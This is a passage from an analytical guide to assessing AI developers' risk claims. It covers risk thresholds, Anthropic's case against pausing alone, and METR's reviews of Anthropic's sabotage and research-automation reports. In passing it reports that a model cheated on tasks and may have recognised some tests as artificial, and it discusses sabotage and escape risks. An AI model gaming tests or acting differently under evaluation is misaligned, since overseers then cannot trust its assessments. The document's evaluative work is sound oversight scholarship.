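### Ways to defend a level of risk

The most direct defence is a numerical limit. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have set several.

| Field | What the figure covers | Limit or goal |
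|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | A nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| US nuclear power | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| British industry, including nuclear | Death of any one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British industry | One accident that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 per year |
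| Aviation | Each type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The first row comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals. The British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which also treats a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Whether an AI developer passes an assessment can depend on how the assessor measures risk. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills one person in a thousand worldwide, or about 8 million people. Each person's risk of dying in it is 1 in a million a year, the level that the British regulator calls broadly acceptable. But the regulator's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. The pandemic is five times as likely as that and would kill 160,000 times as many people. An assessor should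 therefore ask for a limit on the size of a disaster as well as on the risk to each person.

One objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet show whether an AI developer meets it. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable data on new attackers using new models. A company could therefore comply by producing a convenient estimate.

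A developer can also defend the amount of risk it accepts by comparison with other industries. This stops it from treating its own comfort as the standard, but the comparison has to cover how regulators reached their figures. Aviation regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to faults in the aircraft's systems. They assumed about a hundred kinds of catastrophic fault and divided the allowance among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. An AI company that borrows the one-in-a-billion figure without dividing a total risk among possible faults misses the most useful part of the method. The comparison also weakens as the possible harm grows, since no air crash could kill a large part of humanity.

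British safety law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapse underground, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An AI developer, for example, could adopt a safeguard that halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The safeguard would save five lives a year on average, worth $50 million if we value each at $10 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to $50 million a year on it. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the developer would have to spend up to $150 million a year.

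This approach doesn't require an exact estimate of total risk, but a developer that counts losing ground to rivals against a safeguard can judge almost any safeguard disproportionate. The approach also sets no upper limit on risk, so a developer could comply by adopting the best practicable safeguards even if they left a risk as large as a 5% chance of catastrophe. The British regulator avoids this second problem by combining the duty with the upper limits in the table.

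Anthropic claims that the benefits of its work to society outweigh the risks. It lists benefits such as tools for testing models, advice to policymakers and discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, but doesn't quantify the benefits or the risks. An assessor should ask which of these benefits require Anthropic to have one of the world's most capable models. Some safety research probably does, but Anthropic could offer nonprofits discounts on a less capable model.

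She can at least put rough numbers on the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports the company's August estimates for novel biological weapons, which Anthropic expects would do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. Its high estimate of the likelihood is 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year. Anthropic also says that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage a year, so a 0.2% chance of something ten times worse could mean twice that. These figures don't isolate Claude's contribution, but if a model raised the chance by a tenth, its benefits would have to outweigh tens of billions of dollars in expected harm every year. The main objection to such calculations is that a gain to one group doesn't compensate another for its losses.

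Finally, whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on whether the people exposed to it have consented. A mountaineer may accept a risk that it would be wrong to impose on her, and an airline passenger at least chooses to fly. No developer can get agreement from everyone a pandemic might kill, and if unanimous consent were necessary, one person could veto any technology. Developers can instead ask representative groups, or governments can decide on the public's behalf. If neither has happened, a company can still argue that people would accept the risk if they understood it, but it is then predicting other people's views while having an interest in the answer.

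### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most companies use capability thresholds instead of stating a limit on risk. Researchers have proposed several ways to connect capability thresholds to risk limits.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies set risk thresholds, which define the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, use these to help set capability thresholds, and then make most decisions with the capability thresholds. It would give risk thresholds a more direct role once risk estimates improve. This is sensible, but an error in a risk estimate carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to see, so the company should publish how it derived one from the other.

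*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the basis for SaferAI's criteria, proposes a tighter connection. The developer states a tolerance and then sets pairs of measurable conditions, so that if a model reaches a certain score, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. For example, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year might imply that once a model can troubleshoot laboratory work at an expert's level, jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. It is hard to show that 1% is strict enough. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets of this kind for its deployment safeguards, and none gave reasons in advance to believe that its pairs of conditions would keep risk within its tolerance.

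Other researchers recommend modelling scenarios from an attacker's first attempt to the final harm and assigning each a risk tier. This makes the assumptions easy to challenge, but it covers only the scenarios somebody has thought of.

### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

All these approaches concern how much risk one developer may create. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic argues that this risk shouldn't be judged in isolation, because what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer promises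 to pause alone.

The argument compares marginal risk, which is what one developer adds to the danger that others already create, with absolute risk. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" in two senses. In the policy it means the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards, while in the February report it means the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. An assessor should check which sense applies to a given rating.

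The argument needs four premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Evidence it would need | What we know |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused | How rivals reacted to earlier pauses | Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen |
| Those rivals protect their models less well | A comparison of safeguards in use, not only of policies | Outsiders can compare the policies but rarely the practice |
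| Anthropic would lose much of its ability to reduce risk | Which research and influence depend on a leading model | Anthropic gives examples, but doesn't estimate the loss |
| That loss would outweigh the risk Anthropic removes by pausing | Estimates of both, including its effect on rivals' speed | Anthropic calls its effect on rivals difficult to analyse |

Rival developers don't always race ahead. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. But one company's delay is weak evidence about how the whole industry would respond to a long pause by Anthropic.

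The last premise is the most doubtful, because Anthropic may be speeding up its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that other developers could train on its models' outputs, work out its methods from its products, or raise more money because it has shown that AI sells. It also gives reasons why faster progress might reduce risk, such as preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. Mowshowitz thinks the competitive pressure has had a large effect on OpenAI in particular. If he is right, a pause might slow the companies that Anthropic says would overtake it.

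Anthropic's policy sets extra requirements for decisions that rely on marginal risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report, but if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it. If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

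These are useful safeguards against a convenient argument, but Anthropic decides when they apply. If it rates the industry's risk as low, it doesn't have to do the extra analysis. An assessor should check that rating as carefully as the marginal analysis.

### Ten developers with small risks

Suppose ten developers each add an independent 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Nobody has argued that 1% a year is acceptable, and it is 50 times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Yet each developer can truthfully say that its own share is small, and that if it left, the yearly risk would fall only from about 1% to 0.9%.

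Anthropic would reply that leaving might not achieve that reduction, because its customers, staff and investors would go elsewhere and the other nine might become more dangerous. If each rival's risk rose by more than about 11%, from 0.1% to above 0.111%, the nine would together add more than the 0.1% that Anthropic's departure removed, and the world would be worse off. If the departure relieved the pressure on them and each one's risk fell to 0.09%, the total would fall to about 0.8%. The dispute is therefore over whether leaving would raise or lower rivals' risk, and by how much. Anthropic should publish its estimate.

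Marginal reasoning is more convincing for biological weapons than for misalignment. A terrorist who can't use one company's model may use another that is just as capable and less protected, so one developer's restraint may do little to prevent misuse. But each company that trains a powerful model creates a separate risk that its model will escape or deceive it, and a company that stops training removes that risk.

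The marginal risk from each developer also looks smallest when the total risk is highest. In the LessWrong discussion *marginal risk is bs*, a commenter offered a deliberately simple calculation. Its numbers are consistent with each developer having an 80% chance of building superintelligence, and superintelligence, once built, bringing doom 90% of the time. With two developers the chance of doom is 86.4%, and a third raises it by only 2.88 percentage points, to 89.28%. But each of the three can claim to be the third, so their claimed shares add up to less than 9 points and nobody takes responsibility for the other 80 or so. The commenter accepted the objection that the calculation ignores the possibility that developers might coordinate.

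#### A baseline that keeps rising

It is often reasonable to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety policies are most valuable where a model adds such risk, and few people would want a company to restrict information that is in every library. This approach becomes a problem when the existing tools include other companies' AI models.

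*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons does not rule out the second comparison, which can hide a large total increase in risk. If every new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the last one, the likelihood more than doubles after eight releases, even though no company reports an increase above 10%. An assessor should ask for both comparisons.

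Some policies go further and let a company weaken its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards could fall suddenly, if one company's lapse allows several others to follow, or gradually, through increases in risk too small to notice. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened the exception. GovAI points out that such a clause gives a company an incentive to understate the risk it adds. GovAI thinks it was better for Anthropic to drop its promise openly than to keep one it wouldn't honour.

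The argument against pausing unilaterally may well justify Anthropic's decision to continue development, but it can't show that the resulting total risk is acceptable. It also gives Anthropic strong reasons to help lower that risk, and GovAI says that by this logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The argument also supports promises to slow down if others do. Anthropic has made two such promises for its most advanced future models. One applies only when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful, and the other only when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell, in which case neither promise binds it.

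### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues argue that companies' policies make sense only if the companies are confident about dangers they haven't measured. This objection is more basic than one about how much risk the companies accept.

Collman and colleagues argue that a developer that tests for the dangers it can foresee and finds nothing alarming is justified in carrying on only if the danger from everything else is small. That includes dangers it didn't foresee, abilities that the tests failed to detect, and safeguards that don't work. Collman and colleagues say that no company estimates this remaining danger, so each is assuming that it is small. They think that assumption is unreasonable given how poorly anyone understands these systems.

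The clearest example from Collman and colleagues is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, the company left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was not yet well enough understood. But in the same policy, it promised a compelling case that none of the threats it wasn't evaluating posed a substantial risk. As Collman and colleagues point out, poor understanding of a danger isn't evidence that it is small.

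If a developer wants to keep its total yearly risk of catastrophe below 0.1%, that total has to include dangers it hasn't listed. The developer must therefore be more than 99.9% sure that none of those unlisted dangers will cause a catastrophe that year.

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish and explain their estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, along with the residual risk they would accept. They would allow guesses, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe from causes nobody has anticipated, because a 20% risk calls for a very different decision than a 0.2% risk. They answer the objection that critics would attack any number by saying that the purpose of publishing the numbers is to let critics do so.

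The best argument for leaving out an estimate of total risk is that a made-up number can be worse than none. There is no sound method for estimating dangers nobody has thought of, and a company under commercial pressure would probably guess low. Executives and regulators might then treat the guess as a measurement. A developer can also act cautiously without a number, for example by increasing a model's capabilities gradually, limiting its access to important systems and watching for small failures before large ones become possible. On this view, a developer that gives no estimate is admitting that it doesn't know the total risk rather than claiming that the risk is low.

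That answer is a good reason not to demand one precise figure, but it doesn't justify refusing to give a range. Anthropic has since given one. According to Mowshowitz, its August estimates for novel biological weapons run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. From a range that wide, the public can learn that the company doesn't know whether this risk is tiny or among the most serious in the world. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low, partly because he expects more attempts by states and more accidental releases than Anthropic does.

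A developer that admits it doesn't know how large the remaining risk is has to act on that uncertainty, and it can't also claim to know that the risk is acceptable. Collman and colleagues judged policies from March 2025 and earlier. Anthropic has since improved by giving an overall rating and by raising its rating for misalignment partly because of uncertainty, but it still hasn't said how uncertain it would have to be before it stopped.

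### Who gains and who bears the risk

Whatever level of risk a developer accepts, it gains from that risk in ways that most of the people exposed to it don't. Suppose a release would earn a company $5 billion but carry a 0.1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, which is an expected damage of $20 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. The release is a good bet for its shareholders but a bad one for society as a whole, unless it brings other people at least $15 billion in benefits.

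A model that speeds up medical research could help many of the people it endangers, and an assessor should count that benefit. She should also check who benefits and when, since people in a poor country could bear the full risk of a pandemic years before they can afford the medicines.

One proposed remedy is to require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers charge more for dangerous behaviour and insist on minimum precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the threat of liability may not be enough without insurance, because for many of these companies the most obvious threat to survival is falling behind competitors, not a rare disaster. Premiums would make the company pay now for part of that possible loss. But no insurer could cover $20 trillion, so the largest losses would still fall on the public.

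The developer's stake may bias its judgement, but doesn't prove that judgement wrong. Mowshowitz sees merit on both sides of Anthropic's cost-benefit claim, but says the company "cannot be objective about this". An assessor can test for bias by asking the developer to judge the same level of risk from another company. For example, if Anthropic says a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable for the sake of its safety research, the assessor could ask whether it would accept the same chance from xAI for the sake of benefits that xAI believes in just as sincerely. If it wouldn't, Anthropic should identify the difference and give evidence for it that xAI's own staff would have to take seriously.

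## Testing whether the evidence supports the argument

When a developer calls a risk "very low", it is usually relying on test results, experiments or the opinions of its own staff. After laying out the argument and working out how much risk the developer accepts, an assessor still has to check whether this evidence supports the rating. A rating can be correct even when the evidence for it is too weak. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

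### Questions to ask about each piece of evidence

An assessor can ask the same questions about any test, survey or experiment:

1. Does it measure the ability that the threshold names?
2. Did the testers draw out the model's full ability?
3. How large was the sample?
4. Who graded the results, and what happened to any that were missing?
5. What result would have counted against the developer's claim?

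METR raised points like these about two reports in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work, citing as part of its evidence that people could easily trick the model with jailbreaks or instructions hidden in text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that this is barely evidence, since how easily someone can trick a model has little to do with how well it works.

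"Elicitation" means drawing out a model's full ability. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. Voting can make a mediocre model look reliable. If a model chooses correctly between two answers 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. METR wasn't alarmed, because the set-up was impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below what sabotage would probably take. A developer whose model is close to a threshold can't so easily dismiss the possibility that such a set-up would take the model past it.

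Small samples are a problem mainly when a developer wants to show that something almost never happens. If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 14% for 20 attempts and 1% for 300. So a developer can't claim from 20 failed attempts alone that the model would succeed less than once in a hundred.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it had largely left the grading of some small tests of Opus 4.6 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Models from the same family may miss the same problems, so an assessor should ask how many of the grades a person checked. Anthropic handled some missing results better. When an automated scan failed on 4% of its training tasks, it had people check that the unscanned tasks looked no more worrying than the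 rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability being tested, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions are sensible. A developer deserves credit for admitting an error in its own test, but the error is still evidence about how carefully it tests.

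Developers' most common omission is not saying what evidence would prove them wrong. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would contradict its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do. For example, if Anthropic had written down in advance that Opus 4.6 would fail at least eight of ten specified week-long projects, and the model then completed five, outsiders could have seen that the prediction was wrong.

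### The survey behind Anthropic's rating

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers the danger that AI systems could automate research, including AI research itself. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the whole job of one of the company's entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other sciences, and concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low.

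METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades the main claims in this argument separately. A "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty without affecting the key conclusion, and a "critical" issue is serious enough that METR rejects that conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
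| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| It would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but was unsure whether the low risk followed from the model's limits.

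Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The lowest answer anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 employees had thought it was 30%, Anthropic would have got a unanimous result that sounded reassuring, even though a 30% chance of reaching the threshold in three months is far from "very low". METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

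Five of the 16 first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It still rated the follow-up a minor issue, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

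Contacting only these five people is a problem even if the conversations were neutral. Some of the 11 who chose "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. Anthropic looked for mistakes only among the people whose answers implied more risk, so its corrections could only make the model look less capable. It could have avoided this by contacting all 16, or a random sample of them.

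One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR thought an accurate summary would be that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

How much the missing answer matters depends on what the person would have said. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and none of them thought the model likely to meet the threshold, up to 17% of all its researchers could plausibly have thought so. With none out of 15, that figure would rise to only 18%, but with one out of 16 it would rise to 26%. Whatever the person would have said, readers didn't know an answer was missing, so they couldn't allow for it. METR rated the miscount a significant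 issue and the small sample only a minor one.

The survey's wording could also have influenced respondents. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether to rule this higher safety level out or in. In the table with the key question, Anthropic asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor issue and recommended neutral wording. Employees who know which answer would bring stricter requirements may unintentionally lean towards the other.

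More fundamentally, METR doubts whether people can answer such questions accurately at all. In its trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. These developers overestimated AI, so the trial doesn't suggest that Anthropic's staff underestimated it. But if people can be that wrong about their own finished work, their forecasts of what a new model will do in three months aren't a good basis for ruling out a danger. METR was especially sceptical of forecasts about models the respondents had not used much.

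#### The scenario Anthropic left out

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic considered only full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research, no AI would have completely replaced a researcher. AI progress could still speed up enormously and bring the dangers that worried Anthropic. METR rated the omission of partial automation a significant issue.

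METR had a similar objection to Anthropic's use of AI research as a proxy. METR thinks AI will probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly, for example by comparing models with human experts in several sciences. If AI automated some branch of biology first, a survey of AI researchers would be unlikely to reveal it.

#### Why METR still agreed

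METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic privately supplied more, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this additional evidence meaningful but still not enough. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

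A quiet period is usually poor evidence about rare disasters, such as the theft of model weights, but it is better evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's whole job. Many thousands of customers had a strong reason to find out, and anyone who succeeded would probably have told people. However, Anthropic could not have used this evidence when it first released the model. The risk was very low in February, but METR didn't have enough evidence to agree until after months of public use.

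METR published two versions of its review, the original and an update that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic planned to state clearly that one respondent had never answered the key question, so in the update METR withdrew that issue and a minor one, and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR still found the evidence inadequate, because the corrections described the survey more accurately but didn't fix its coarse options, leading wording or missing scenario. METR recommends that people read the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

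### A true conclusion and a supported one

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), the philosopher Bertrand Russell describes a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he doesn't know the time, and if he relies on the clock again an hour later he will be wrong. Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 had a similar problem, because a survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance may well give the same reassuring result whether or not the model deserves it.

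A calculation with invented numbers shows what this means for the next model. Let's say the survey comes back "no" 95% of the time for a model that can't replace a researcher, but also 60% of the time for a model that can. If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that Opus 4.6 can replace one, a "no" should lower her estimate to

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

For a more capable successor, she might start at 40%, and the same "no" from the survey would lower her estimate only to about 30%. Almost all of her confidence about Opus 4.6 came from what she believed before the survey, and that belief becomes less reasonable as models become more capable. If the survey wrongly returned "no" only 5% of the time, her estimate for the successor would fall to about 3%.

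The quality of the evidence matters even when a decision turns out well, because a safety policy governs many decisions, most of them about models that don't exist yet. If the company accepts a weak survey as sufficient once, its staff have a precedent for accepting it again when the answer is wrong. The public also can't observe the true level of risk directly, so outsiders can judge only by the quality of the evidence. Anthropic could fairly object that people care about whether they are in danger, not about how well a company writes up its reasons. This is a strong objection for a single decision that has already turned out well, and METR didn't suggest that anyone should have withdrawn Opus 4.6.

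The same distinction affects how a developer should word its ratings. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August 2026, it added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web. This is good practice, because a rating that reflects the strength of the evidence gives readers a warning before a disaster happens.

### How METR's reviews changed over a year

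METR's conclusions about Anthropic's models have remained fairly stable, while its opinion of the evidence has not.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agrees | Rigorous enough in total |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agrees, partly because of weeks of public use | Several supporting claims are weak |
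| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agrees, relying substantially on outside evidence | Inadequate |

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic about each of the nine routes by which it thought sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. METR listed three significant and nine minor issues in the final report, down from six and 17 in an earlier version of its review. Most of the drop seems to have come from Anthropic revising its report in response. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some simple misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it considered this unlikely given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

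By March 2026, there were eight routes, and METR only "mostly" agreed about three of them. It had two major disagreements. It doubted Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals, because the model may have recognized that some tests were artificial, and because Anthropic and others had seen it misbehave in smaller ways, such as cheating on tasks. METR also thought Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do, mainly a small staff survey that METR didn't expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR was already criticizing this kind of evidence two months before its May review.

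The models' growing abilities explain much of this change. In 2025, Anthropic could point to clear errors that Opus 4 made on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By February 2026, it had run out of tests that Opus 4.6 failed, so it relied on asking people instead. METR also came to depend more on a model's record after release. In March it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer can't have before it releases a model.

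METR marks claims as "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain" without giving probabilities, which is the same weakness that Anthropic's verbal ratings have. Yet METR criticized Anthropic's survey for offering staff an answer option that covered everything from 0% to 50%.

### The models of summer 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, again rated the risk from automated research "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less sure this time.

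METR reviewed two parts of that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading that apparently refers to this review, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

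METR looked much more closely at automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's explanation that AI probably caused most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting people rather than by doing research on its own. This is very close to the scenario that METR had said in May was missing from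 Anthropic's argument. People surveyed only on whether a model could replace a researcher might have kept answering "no" throughout the speed-up.

An assessor should ask the same questions about METR's evidence as about Anthropic's. Scores on an index that Anthropic maintains grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment has a wider range, from about 1.3 to 3. The wider range is appropriate because the confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of this.

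The staff's estimates deserve as much scepticism in November as they did in May. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If the company is progressing only twice as fast, either employees are overestimating the help they get or something else, such as the supply of computing power, is limiting what their extra work achieves. METR calls these reports hard to interpret. It found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months but wasn't confident about that, having changed its mind several times as more data arrived.

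Most readers can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An assessor can record that a reviewer with access to the data found a roughly twofold speed-up, but she should not describe the evidence as public. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would analyze where it stands against its own policy. When that analysis appears, the assessor should look for the result that would have led the company to conclude that it had crossed a threshold.

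### What a null result can justify

Randomized trials avoid many of the problems with surveys because they measure what people do with a model instead of what people think it can do. Their results can still be misleading, especially when researchers find no clear effect.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns whether people with basic training could make and use a weapon, and this study measured that ability much better than a written biology exam would.

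Too few people finished for the result to show that AI doesn't help novices make weapons. The percentages correspond to four out of 77 people in the AI group and five out of 76 in the other group, so if two more people in the AI group had finished, AI would have appeared to help. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups at 0.22 to 2.8, which means AI could have cut the completion rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it.

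If AI had really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. To have an 80% chance, Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had. An assessor should do this calculation whenever a developer cites a null result, because a small enough trial will almost never detect an effect, even when there is one.

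Hong and colleagues got more information from their data by combining the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have had no effect or even slightly reduced success, but most of the interval is above 1, where AI helps. AI users were slightly less likely to complete the whole set of tasks, which is consistent with this estimate because many people succeeded at some tasks without finishing the set.

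Whether this supports a developer's policy depends on how much help the policy treats as "significant". If "significant" means multiplying someone's chance of success by ten, the trial is good evidence that the models in question didn't help novices that much with tasks like these. If it means doubling the chance, the trial can't rule that out, because 2 is well inside the interval. Anthropic doesn't define how much help is significant in its current threshold, so neither the company nor its critics can show that the trial supports their side.

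Small effects on separate tasks can also multiply. If an attacker had to complete three independent tasks and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole attempt would be 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely to succeed. With the ends of the interval in place of 1.4, that figure would range from 0.4 to 18. This is only an illustration, since real tasks aren't independent and probabilities can't exceed 100%. But a developer that cites a result for one task should explain what it implies for the whole threat model.

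The trial's biggest limitation today is its age, because Hong and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2025 and companies have since released several generations of more capable models. Its null result may not hold for newer models, which may succeed where the old ones fell short. A positive result would have carried over fairly well, since if the 2025 models had clearly helped novices, newer ones without safeguards would probably help them at least as much. It would therefore be a mistake to use the null result to justify weaker safeguards in late 2026.

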